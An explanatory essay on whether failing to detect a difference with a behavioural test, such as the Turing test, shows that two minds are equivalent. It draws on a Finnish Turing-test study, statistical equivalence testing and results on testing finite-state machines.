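# Whether failing to detect a difference with a behavioural test shows two minds are equivalent

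## What does it mean to say that two minds are equivalent?

A behavioural test compares two systems only by how they respond to questions or tasks. Examples include a school exam and a typed conversation in which a judge tries to work out whether a hidden partner is a person or a machine. When such a test finds no difference between a person and a machine, some people conclude that the two think alike. Whether that follows depends on how small a difference the test could have detected and on what "alike" means.

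In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen, in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland play such a game in Finnish. Each player, acting as judge, typed questions to two hidden witnesses. One was another player and the other was ChatGPT 5.2, a language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage and which writes by making this prediction repeatedly. One judge asked both witnesses what tips they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer advised, in colloquial Finnish, against stressing about other people's opinions. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge went by style, noting a missing comma and a slangy verb form. Overall, the judges did about as well as they would have by guessing: 17 picked out the human, 16 picked the machine, and three were too unsure to count either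 way.

Segersven and Henttonen give the usual inference from such a result in their introduction, that a computer that a human cannot tell from a human demonstrates human-like intelligence. They do not rely on it themselves, since a low score for the judges could come from skilful imitation or from weak judging. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that current language models are generally intelligent. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their main ground, that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should do the same with machines. This is still a claim about what the machines can do. Chen and colleagues call them "more alien and more human than anyone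 imagined", so a reader who concludes that they think as people do is making a further inference.

The Finnish outcome is a null result, meaning that the test found no reliable difference. A null result does not require an exact tie. In another experiment, judges took a language model for the human 56 per cent of the time, which UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* still describes as "statistically indistinguishable" from the people it competed with. The value of a null result depends on the test's sensitivity, which is how small a difference the test can detect. Kitchen scales marked in steps of five grams may show the same weight for two letters that differ by one gram, while a jeweller's balance will show the difference.

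A test with few trials can miss a real difference. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of their own team from ten years of private messages, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the real person from the imitation. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. A fair coin splits at least that unevenly about one time in four, so the result counts as null. Yet if judges kept choosing correctly at that rate, a thousand rounds would easily reveal the difference. Wellyanto and colleagues say they could have detected only large effects.

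### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the conversational test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" but refused to answer it by defining "think", because a definition taken from ordinary usage would turn the matter into an opinion poll. He instead described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced his original question with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's part as when a man plays it.

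On this wording, the game compares two error rates. If interrogators are wrong in 30 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine does well if they are wrong about as often when it plays, even if they still do better than chance. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, accordingly treats the game between man and woman as part of the scoring. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, prefer a more literal reading, in which the machine has to pass as a woman before a judge who does not suspect that a machine is present. Copeland objects that Turing later gives the woman's part to a man. In the usual modern version, which the Finnish study followed, there is no game between man and woman, and the judge only has to choose between a person and a machine.

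Turing set no pass mark for his test. The figures that people quote come from a prediction he introduced with "I believe". He thought that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a thousand million binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes this prediction from the test, in which the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. People often confuse the two. Hayes and Ford treat the prediction as a goal, with conversations of ten minutes and a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. In 2014 enthusiasts announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition.

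A 70 per cent success rate could not serve as a threshold for "no difference", because a judge who guesses blindly is right half the time. Interrogators who are right in 70 games out of 100 have found a difference, since luck would very rarely produce that result.

In the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (January 1952), Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that has to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end. The change fits Kabbach's (2025) claim in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the "average interrogator" of 1950 is an average over many judges. On that reading, one judge's failure to identify the machine is weak evidence. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, that Turing now expected to wait "at least 100 years" before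 a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". This is half a century later than his earlier forecast, but the two need not conflict, because five minutes with an average interrogator is a much less sensitive test than unlimited questioning.

Turing also claimed less for success in the imitation game than many of his readers have. He considers the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He calls this objection very strong, and replies only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Copeland infers that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking rather than a definition. On this reading, success is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails might still think. None of this commits Turing to the view that a successful machine thinks in the same way as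 its human rival.

### Four claims in one word

Calling two minds "equivalent" can mean at least four different things. An example shows how three of them differ. Two schoolchildren, Anna and Ben, take a test of twenty multiplications from the times tables up to 12 × 12, and both answer every question correctly. Anna calculates each answer, while Ben recalls it from the tables he has memorised.

Output equivalence means that two systems give the same answers, or equally good ones, on the tests they were actually given. Anna and Ben have it, and their marks are enough to prove it. The witnesses in Finland gave, at most, equally good answers. Their answers to the question about childhood had hardly anything in common, but the counts suggest that the judges found the machine about as convincing as the people.

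Full behavioural equivalence means that two systems would respond alike to every possible test, including tests that nobody ever runs. If the children are asked for 13 × 17, Anna adds 170 and 51 and says 221, while Ben has no memorised answer to recall. They were never equivalent in this sense, but their twenty perfect answers didn't reveal the difference because every question came from inside the table. Some readers of Turing set the standard near this level. LSE Impact Blog's *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* (2014), which presents the views of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, describes the aim as a system that can do everything a person with a mind can do, so that people cannot tell it from a real person.

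Two systems have process equivalence if they reach their answers by the same kind of steps and use the same kind of representations (internal forms in which they hold information). Anna and Ben lack it even on 7 × 8, where their answers agree. If Ben had somehow memorised every multiplication that anyone could ever set, he would match Anna everywhere but still be looking up his answers. Philosophers have imagined a machine that holds conversations in the same way, by looking up its replies. Two systems can also share a process and give different answers. For example, two children may use the same method of long multiplication and get different marks because one of them is careless about carrying.

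Turing's sample dialogue includes an answer that a person and a machine could reach in different ways. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A person makes that mistake by losing a carried digit, while a machine, as Turing explains later in the paper, would make mistakes deliberately to confuse the interrogator.

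Turing also notes that an oral examination is a way to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Asking Ben for 13 × 17 is a very short oral examination. It is still a behavioural test, since the examiner learns only what Ben says, but it is a better one than the twenty questions before it.

The fourth claim, sameness of experience, is that being one system feels the same as being the other. Neither Anna and Ben's marks nor their answers to harder questions show what it feels like to either of them to think of 56. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" before anyone called it the equal of a brain. Turing replied that on the strictest version of this demand nobody could be sure that any other person thinks, and that people avoid the endless argument through a "polite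 convention that everyone thinks". He did not deny that consciousness was mysterious. His reply is a fair defence of crediting others with thought on the evidence of conversation, but it does not show that those who pass a conversational test have the same experiences.

Part of the disagreement over the *Nature* comment comes from confusing these claims. In a reader's comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that people credit others with intelligence when they believe the others produce the same outputs "in appropriately similar ways". He thinks that knowing a speaker is an unaided human is itself evidence, which we lack when a machine answers. Chen and colleagues consider it a double standard to ask more of machines than of people. Maudlin's argument is stronger if the issue is process equivalence, though Ben's case shows that a human brain does not guarantee the expected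 method. If the issue is only which tasks a system can do, its origins matter much less.

### The argument from better tests

The case against inferring equivalence from a null result can be set out in four steps.

1. A behavioural test reveals only differences that exceed its sensitivity, and only in the kinds of behaviour that it samples.
2. A null result therefore leaves open any difference that is too small for the test or that lies where the test did not look.
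3. Tests have become more sensitive over time, and later tests have found differences that earlier ones missed.
4. So a null result on present tests does not establish that two systems are equivalent.

Hayes and Ford (1995) write that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because there is always the question "what if one had looked harder, or differently?" Looking harder means running more trials or measuring the same thing more finely, which would have helped Wellyanto and colleagues. But only a different question could separate Anna from Ben, who could answer ten thousand more questions from inside the table without a mistake.

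The argument needs only steps 1 and 2. A test that leaves room for a difference has not ruled it out, even if no better test is ever developed. Step 3 answers the reasonable objection that the remaining differences are merely imaginable and can be ignored. If better tests have often found differences that earlier tests missed, the remaining ones are a practical concern. But step 3 is a historical claim, and it may be true in one field and false in another. Hayes and Ford give an example that supports it. Some people found Eliza, an early conversation program, quite human-like when it first appeared, but judges in the later Loebner competition identified many programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to it.

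Whether failing to detect a difference shows that two minds are equivalent depends on the kind of equivalence claimed. If two children give the same twenty answers on a test, we can compare the answers directly and see that their outputs are equivalent. Those answers don't establish full behavioural equivalence, which also covers tests that nobody has run. Even a perfect match in behaviour might not show that two minds use the same processes or have the same experiences.

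The argument does not show that a difference exists. Its four steps would apply equally to two children who both calculate by the same method and score 20 out of 20, so it cannot be evidence that a given pair differs. A long, thorough test that finds no difference may still be a good reason to think two systems are similar, even though it does not prove they are equivalent.

The argument also doesn't establish whether a difference, once found, matters. Turing deliberately excluded some differences from his test. He had his players type so that voice and appearance would not count, and he told his radio audience, as IEEE Spectrum reports, that he was not interested in the brain's having "the consistency of cold porridge". Ben's trouble with 13 × 17 matters a good deal to his mathematics teacher, but not to a shopkeeper whose quantities and prices never go above twelve.

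## How much evidence is a result of "no difference found"?

Segersven and Henttonen reported that ChatGPT 5.2 had passed their Finnish Turing test, based on one final verdict from each of 36 judges. They also published the underlying figures, so readers can work out which differences between the machine and the people the verdicts rule out and which they leave open.

### What 36 verdicts can exclude

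Each judge asked at least three questions, then rated their confidence in the final choice from 1 to 4. Segersven and Henttonen counted a choice as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest rating. They then calculated an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and 0 if there are as many right verdicts as wrong ones. With 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, it is 1/36, or 0.03. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around their average, was 0.97, close to the maximum because nearly every judge scored either 1 or −1.

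Segersven and Henttonen used a significance test to decide whether 0.03 differed from zero. Such a test assumes that there is no difference (here, that judges in general would average zero) and gives the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted in advance that the judges would beat chance, and had set the rule that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The p-value was 0.865, so the model passed.

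A p-value of 0.865 is calculated by assuming that the judges were guessing, so it cannot measure how likely that is, and it does not mean there is an 86.5 per cent chance that they were. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that p-values can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

A rule that counts a non-significant result as a pass also makes small experiments easier to pass. If only five judges had taken part and all five had picked out the human, the result would not be significant on a simple two-sided test, because five coin tosses come out all heads or all tails one time in 16, which is more than 5 per cent. The machine would therefore pass even though every judge had correctly identified it.

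The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered the misreading of non-significant findings a far greater problem than the opposite mistake of overrating small but significant ones. The misreading remains common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a count from the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, where about 38 per cent of the articles with non-significant results accepted that there was no effect. Researchers on animal minds seem a little more careful. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* reports 18 flat claims of "no effect" among 63 interpretations of non-significant results in abstracts.

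A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. For the Finnish study, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of judges gives 0.97 / 6 = 0.16. The interval extends about twice that distance on either side of the average, from −0.30 to 0.36.

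If no judge is undecided, the proportion of correct verdicts is (1 + ratio) / 2, so the limits of −0.30 and 0.36 correspond to judges who are right 35 and 68 per cent of the time. Guessing, at 50 per cent, is near the middle of this range, but the verdicts are also consistent with a population of judges who correctly identify the machine in about two games out of three.

The top of the range is just below the 70 per cent in Turing's prediction. Thirty-six games were therefore about enough to support a claim like his, but far too few to show that judges cannot tell the difference.

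Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, describe a surgical trial whose conclusion also went beyond its data. The investigators declared that removing the adenoids was not effective against further ear infections. The confidence interval excluded the 25-point reduction in risk that they had hoped to find, but it included a reduction of 18 points, which many patients would welcome.

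Researchers can anticipate this problem by calculating a test's power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. If Finnish judges in general are right 60 per cent of the time, an experiment with 36 of them would give a significant result only about 23 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80 per cent, which this study would reach only if judges in general were right at least about 73 per cent of the time.

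More data from the same people can make a null result firmer. The Finnish judges also gave a verdict after every question, 178 in all. Segersven and Henttonen averaged each judge's verdicts before comparing the judges, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.53, because an average of several verdicts varies less than a single one. The mean was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. This null result is firmer than the headline one, but most of these verdicts came partway through a conversation, when the judge had seen less.

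### How to demonstrate sameness

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers test the entire population. But researchers can show that a difference is smaller than an amount they agreed in advance to ignore, called the equivalence margin.

Medicine regulators have worked this way for decades. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the body absorbs the copy as it absorbs the original. In the usual study, healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and researchers measure the peak concentration of the drug in the blood and the total exposure over time. The law, as quoted in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), requires that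 the rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference". If regulators took this phrase to mean a non-significant p-value, a company could pass by running a study too small to detect a difference.

The FDA instead looks at the ratio between the two products' averages and generally requires its 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between 80.00 and 125.00 per cent. (The limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 80 is to 100 as 100 is to 125.) A copy whose average matches the original will fail if the study is so small that the interval runs from 75 to 133 per cent. A copy with an interval from 90 to 97 per cent will pass, even though the study found that the body absorbs slightly less of it. Under this rule, running a small study lowers a company's chance of passing. Companies also have to submit their failed studies of the same formulation, so they can't repeat a study until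 one succeeds and report only that one.

FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022 draft, made final in May 2026) bases the bioequivalence limits on a clinical judgment that a product outside them should not reach the market. The draft also recommends statistical power of at least 80 per cent.

The method behind this rule is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which Lakens recommends to psychologists. An ordinary significance test begins by assuming no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. The two one-sided tests begin by assuming a difference at least as large as the margin:

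1. Choose a margin before collecting data. For a Turing test it might be an identification ratio of 0.1 in either direction, which means judges who are right between 45 and 55 per cent of the time if none is undecided.
2. Test whether the data are surprisingly high for a true value of −0.1.
3. Test whether the data are surprisingly low for a true value of 0.1.
4. Conclude that the two sources are equivalent, within that margin, only if both tests are significant.

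With each test at the 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval fits inside the margin. The Finnish interval runs from −0.24 to 0.30, far wider than the margin of −0.1 to 0.1. In the two tests, the observed average lies 0.80 standard errors above the lower bound and 0.43 below the upper one, but each distance would have to be at least about 1.7 to show equivalence. The interval would fit a margin slightly wider than ±0.3, but fitting a margin that researchers choose after seeing the data proves very little.

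Adapting Lakens's formula to a single group of judges gives the number of games that a margin of 0.1 would need:

number of games = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.97 / 0.1)² ≈ 806

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent significance level of each test, and the 1.282 comes from 80 per cent power, with the 20 per cent risk of failure split between the two tests. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, and any real difference inside the margin would raise the number of games needed. Roughly 800 games is 22 times as many as the Finnish study had, and halving the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,200. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and only 36 of the 66 people who registered completed the experiment, which helps explain why researchers settle for fewer games.

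Studies of this size are possible if the task is short. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a watermark for text from language models, a hidden pattern that software can later recognise. To test whether the watermark made the text worse, its developers collected human preferences on 6,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one not, and set a margin of 5 percentage points. Preferences differed by 0.38 points overall, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.6 to 1.4, well inside the margin.

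The results for separate languages show why "no significant difference" and "equivalent" need different names. None of the five languages showed a significant difference. English, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese also met the standard for equivalence, but Arabic did not, because with 1,000 pairs and a difference of 2 points, the data could not exclude a difference as large as the margin. Lakens calls such a result undetermined, and the Finnish Turing test is also undetermined with a margin of 0.1. Even a successful claim of equivalence can be narrow. In the watermark study, readers liked the two kinds of text equally well, but the watermark is designed so that a program can tell them apart.

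### How well a judge separates two sources

Percentages of correct answers are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on the test's format. A judge who sees a human and a machine side by side has an easier task than one who sees only one of them and must say which it is. Psychologists often use a measure called d′ (d-prime), which adjusts for the format.

Suppose each witness's answers give the judge an impression of how human the witness is, and this impression can be placed on a scale. The impressions will vary for both people and the machine. If both sets form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge can only guess. At a d′ of 1 the curves overlap a good deal, and at 3 they overlap only slightly.

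In a two-choice game, a sensible judge picks whichever witness seems more human. The proportion of correct choices is then:

proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the judge compares two varying impressions, and the gap between them varies more than either does. A d′ of 1 gives 76 per cent correct, and a d′ of 2 gives 92 per cent. The top of the Finnish interval, 68 per cent, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.66, and a margin of 0.1 on the identification ratio to a d′ of about 0.18.

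When judges assess one witness at a time, d′ also separates a judge's ability to tell people from machines from the judge's readiness to say "human". A suspicious judge might accept 60 per cent of people and 30 per cent of machines as human, while a trusting judge accepts 81 per cent of people and 54 per cent of machines. The machine fools the trusting judge almost twice as often, but both judges have a d′ of 0.78, so they are equally good at telling the two apart. We can conclude little from a report that a program "fooled 54 per cent of judges" unless we know how often the same judges accepted real people.

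Demonstrating equivalence in a short game does not demonstrate it for a long one, because small values of d′ can add up. If a judge sees several independent pieces of evidence and combines them perfectly, d′ grows with the square root of their number. A single exchange with a d′ of 0.18 would leave the judge right 55 per cent of the time, at the edge of the margin. Twenty-five such exchanges would raise d′ to about 0.9, and the judge would be right almost three times in four. In practice, judges forget things and answers overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

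A negative d′ means that the judge reads the evidence the wrong way round. The judges who took a language model for the human 56 per cent of the time would have a d′ of about −0.2. Negative values can cancel positive ones, and something like this seems to have happened in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts by the judges' reasons. The identification ratio was 0.14 when judges relied on memories, feelings and other signs of a personal self, 0.29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, and −0.35 when they relied on language.

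Colloquial Finnish was the worst cue. Judges cited it as a sign of a human writer in 23 verdicts, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The persona prompt had told the model to write as a young Finnish adult and use everyday expressions, which it did. A judge who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases.

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) treats the Turing test as a problem of encoding and readout. Encoding fails when the answers carry no information about which witness is which, and readout fails when the judge does not extract information that is there. The slang verdicts point to a failure of readout, since a simple change of rule would have made most of the wrong verdicts correct. This evidence is limited because Segersven and Henttonen worked out their categories after reading the games and initially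 disagreed on how to classify 39 per cent of the verdicts. It still gives a definite reason to doubt that an average of 0.03 means there was no difference to find.

### How far a null result should change one's mind

A null result is some evidence that no difference exists, because a good test would probably have found one. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's statistical power. *Replication of null results* notes that a study with 80 per cent power has a 20 per cent chance of missing the difference it was designed to detect, and that null results are more ambiguous when power is lower.

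Imagine 200 pairs of systems. In 100 pairs, the two systems differ by some stated amount, and in the other 100 they do not differ at all. Someone picks a pair at random, so the odds of a difference are even. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it correctly gives a null result for 95 of the 100 matching pairs.

If the test has a power of 90 per cent, it misses only 10 of the 100 pairs that differ. Those 10 are among 105 null results, so a null result lowers the probability of a difference from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the power is only 20 per cent, the test misses 80 of the pairs that differ. Those 80 are among 175 null results, so the probability falls only to about 46 per cent, and a null result is very weak evidence against a difference.

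This is Bayesian reasoning, which combines the evidence with how likely the difference seemed beforehand. A sceptic who starts 90 per cent sure of a difference should still think it about as likely as not after a null result from the test with 90 per cent power. A second null result, from an independent test of the same quality, would bring that probability down to about 9 per cent.

The table applies the same calculation to the Finnish result for differences of various sizes. Each row compares one possible success rate with pure guessing, starting from even odds.

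| If judges in general are right | d′ | Chance that 36 games would reveal it | Probability of this difference after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.18 | 9% | 49% |
| 60% of the time | 0.36 | 23% | 45% |
| 65% of the time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| 70% of the time | 0.74 | 67% | 26% |
| 75% of the time | 0.95 | 85% | 13% |

The table slightly understates the study's evidence, because it uses only the fact that the result was not significant. A count of 17 to 16 is as even as 33 decided verdicts can be, and judges who are right 70 per cent of the time would rarely produce it. Guessing makes that count about 12 times as likely as a 70 per cent success rate does, which lowers the probability of the 70 per cent rate from one half to about 8 per cent. Guessing makes the count only 1.6 times as likely as a 60 per cent rate does, which lowers the probability of that rate from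 one half to about 38 per cent. The Finnish verdicts are thus fairly strong evidence that judges playing this game do not have a large advantage, but weak evidence about whether they have a small one.

### Taking the margin from differences among people

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which statistics alone cannot supply. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theory to guide them set it at the smallest difference they have the resources to study. With 36 judges and 80 per cent power, that would be an identification ratio of about 0.47, so the study could at best have ruled out the possibility that judges are right more than 74 per cent of the time. A margin based on resources gives no reason to regard a smaller difference as unimportant. In medicine, patients can sometimes provide the reason. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, researchers treat 9 millimetres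 as the smallest difference that matters, because at that point patients begin to say they feel slightly better.

An obvious standard for comparisons between people and machines is how much people differ from one another. If judges can tell one group of people from another 58 per cent of the time, it seems unreasonable to require a machine to be harder to detect than that. In Turing's original game, the man pretending to be a woman provided such a standard. A modern study could have judges try to tell people under 30 from people over 60 and use their success rate to set the margin. A success rate of 58 per cent would give a margin of 0.16, and about 315 games would then be enough.

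Researchers already use human variation to set margins in smaller tasks. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. Similarly, the FDA allows limits scaled to the original product's variability for drugs whose absorption varies greatly within the same person. For drugs where small changes in dose can be dangerous, it compares the variability of the two products as well as their averages. Comparing both would also make sense for machines, since a model could match the average person while giving much more uniform answers than people.

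A margin based on human disagreement can also be too generous. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could replace one member of a group of human raters without changing how well the group agreed. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and based the margin on the gap in agreement between two separate groups of people. For film ratings, agreement was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. For judgments of whether political statements were true, agreement was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model. The model still failed, because the measurements varied too much to establish equivalence within the margin.

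He and colleagues also replaced human raters with random labels, and the results show that the margin for the political statements was too wide. Random labels lowered agreement only from 0.098 to 0.090, because one rater has little effect in a group of 43 who barely agreed to begin with. That drop of 0.008 was well within the margin of 0.034, so a more precise experiment could have found random labels equivalent to a human rater. The film ratings had a better margin of 0.025, which was smaller than the 0.035 drop that random labels caused. But the p-value for the film ratings tended to fall as He and colleagues resampled the same data more times. Resampling adds no new ratings, so the reported p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence.

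## Could any finite set of tests prove that two systems behave alike?

More games would have reduced the influence of luck on the Finnish result. But suppose each system always gives the same responses to the same sequence of questions, and the tester never misreads a response. The tester can still ask only a finite number of questions. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have worked out what such a tester can know about a machine whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not.

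### Machines that differ later

The usual model of a sealed machine is the finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and latest input determine its output and next state. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) use the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin produces no visible response, but it changes the state, so the next push opens the gate. The machine's state is its memory of everything about past inputs that can still affect later outputs.

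The mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same outcome, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart.

The simplest example is a pair of machines with one button each. Machine A outputs 0 at every press. Machine B outputs 0 for the first n presses and 1 from then on. If n is 10, a tester who stops after ten presses gets the same record from both. An eleventh press would reveal the difference, but not if n were 11.

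A long enough test can distinguish A from any particular B in Moore's theorem. Each B has a definite n, so if the box contains B, a tester who keeps pressing will eventually see a 1, which proves that the box doesn't contain A. But no number of zeros proves that the box contains A, so the tester can never safely stop and declare that it does.

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing’s test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove a similar result for boxes that give a fixed yes or no to each question. An observer asks finitely many questions, choosing each based on earlier answers, and then decides whether the box follows a certain rule. If the observer concludes that it does, the box could be altered to break the rule on any one question the observer did not ask, with its other answers unchanged. The observer would ask the altered box the same questions,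 get the same answers and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

### When the number of states has a limit

B needs n + 1 states, one for each stage of its count. A tester who knows that the box has at most 11 states can therefore rule out every B with n above 10, and eleven presses are enough to rule out the rest.

Moore gave a general limit of this kind. If two machines with n states each differ, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will make them produce different outputs. To prove this, we can pool the states of both machines and sort them into groups that one input cannot separate, then into groups that two inputs cannot separate, and so on. If allowing one more input splits none of the groups, allowing further inputs won't split them either. There are 2n states and the first input gives at least two groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 1 inputs. For machines of unequal size,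 the limit is the total number of states minus one. For A and B this limit is n + 1, and their outputs first differ at exactly that press.

This limit gives the length of a sufficient sequence, but a tester facing an unknown box does not know which sequence to use. Trying all of them soon becomes impractical if there are several inputs. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, described a much shorter procedure, which M. P. Vasilevskii had found independently. The tester has a full description of one machine and wants to know whether the box matches it:

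1. For each state of the known machine, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it from the start.
2. After each of these sequences, try every possible next input. If the box may have extra states, try every longer run of inputs too, adding one input for each extra state.
3. Finish with a few inputs whose outputs, taken together, identify the state that the machine should now be in.

The last step catches what Chow calls a transfer error, in which a machine gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. A tester who tries every input in every state but skips this step can miss such an error, because it affects only later outputs.

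*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state machine. The machine can be pictured as a box with two buttons, a and b, and a light that is on whenever the second-to-last press was a. If an unknown box has at most four states, Moore's limit implies that trying all 128 sequences of seven presses would show whether it matches. Chow's method requires only five sequences: ba, aaaa, aaba, abaa and abba. The tester resets the box before each sequence and watches the light throughout. Any box with at most four states that passes is behaviourally equivalent to the known machine, meaning that the two will match on every sequence, however long.

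The guarantee depends entirely on the limit of four states, and loosening it is expensive. Each extra state doubles the number of sequences for the two-button box. More inputs make the growth steeper. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives the standard upper limit for Chow's method:

number of sequences ≤ (known states)² × (inputs)^(extra states + 1)

Chow applied his method by hand to a set of computer graphics commands with 7 states and 18 inputs. He assumed no extra states, needed about 400 sequences and found eight errors. The table shows what would have happened if he had allowed for extra states.

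| Extra states allowed | Sequences for the two-button box | Upper limit for Chow's graphics commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 882 |
| 1 | 10 | 15,876 |
| 2 | 20 | 285,768 |
| 5 | 160 | about 1.7 billion |
| 10 | 5,120 | about 3 quadrillion |

Moore used machines that work like combination locks to show that no testing method can avoid this growth. A lock with ten buttons and a twenty-digit code needs only 20 states, but its code could be any of 10²⁰. A tester who leaves out one code has not ruled out the lock that opens with it. Trying them all at a million codes a second would take about three million years.

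The limit on states also has to come from outside the test. Chow wrote that "human judgment must be used" to estimate it. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that this limit is hard to estimate in practice, and Vaandrager and Melse say there is usually no sensible way to set a small one for a sealed box. A single extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. One of Chow's cases, a telephone switching design, had 23 states and seven such variables, which could multiply the states by up to 128. He reduced part of the design to 11 states and five inputs before testing.

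Vaandrager and Melse propose an assumption about where extra states lie instead of how many there are. The tester starts from a set of familiar input sequences, usually those that reach each state of the known machine, and assumes that at most k further inputs from one of these will reach any state of the box. With ten inputs and k equal to 3, up to a thousand new states could lie exactly three steps beyond each familiar sequence. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the tests from Chow's method, with k extra states allowed, already cover this far larger class of machines. The tests still miss the twenty-digit lock if k is small, because most of its states lie many steps from the start.

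### Turing's sixteen-figure program

Knowing the size of a machine does not make its behaviour easy to work out. In 1950, Turing replied to the argument that people are not machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. He answered that people might obey laws of behaviour that nobody has found, and that we can never say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the investigation. At two seconds a reply, that would be long enough to test about 16 billion numbers, fewer than two in every million possible ones.

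The main obstacle is a lack of computing power rather than a shortage of replies. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, 20 replies could hold more information than the whole program, since a sixteen-figure number holds about 53 binary digits. An investigator with unlimited computing power could check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs against the replies and rule out nearly all of them, but no real investigator could.

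Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, take Turing to be arguing by analogy that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years, and they find the argument persuasive. Turing's program is a counterexample to the claim that observation always uncovers a machine's rules, but it does not show that brains are equally hard to work out. Neuroscientists can also measure what happens inside a brain, while Turing's challenger sees only the program's replies.

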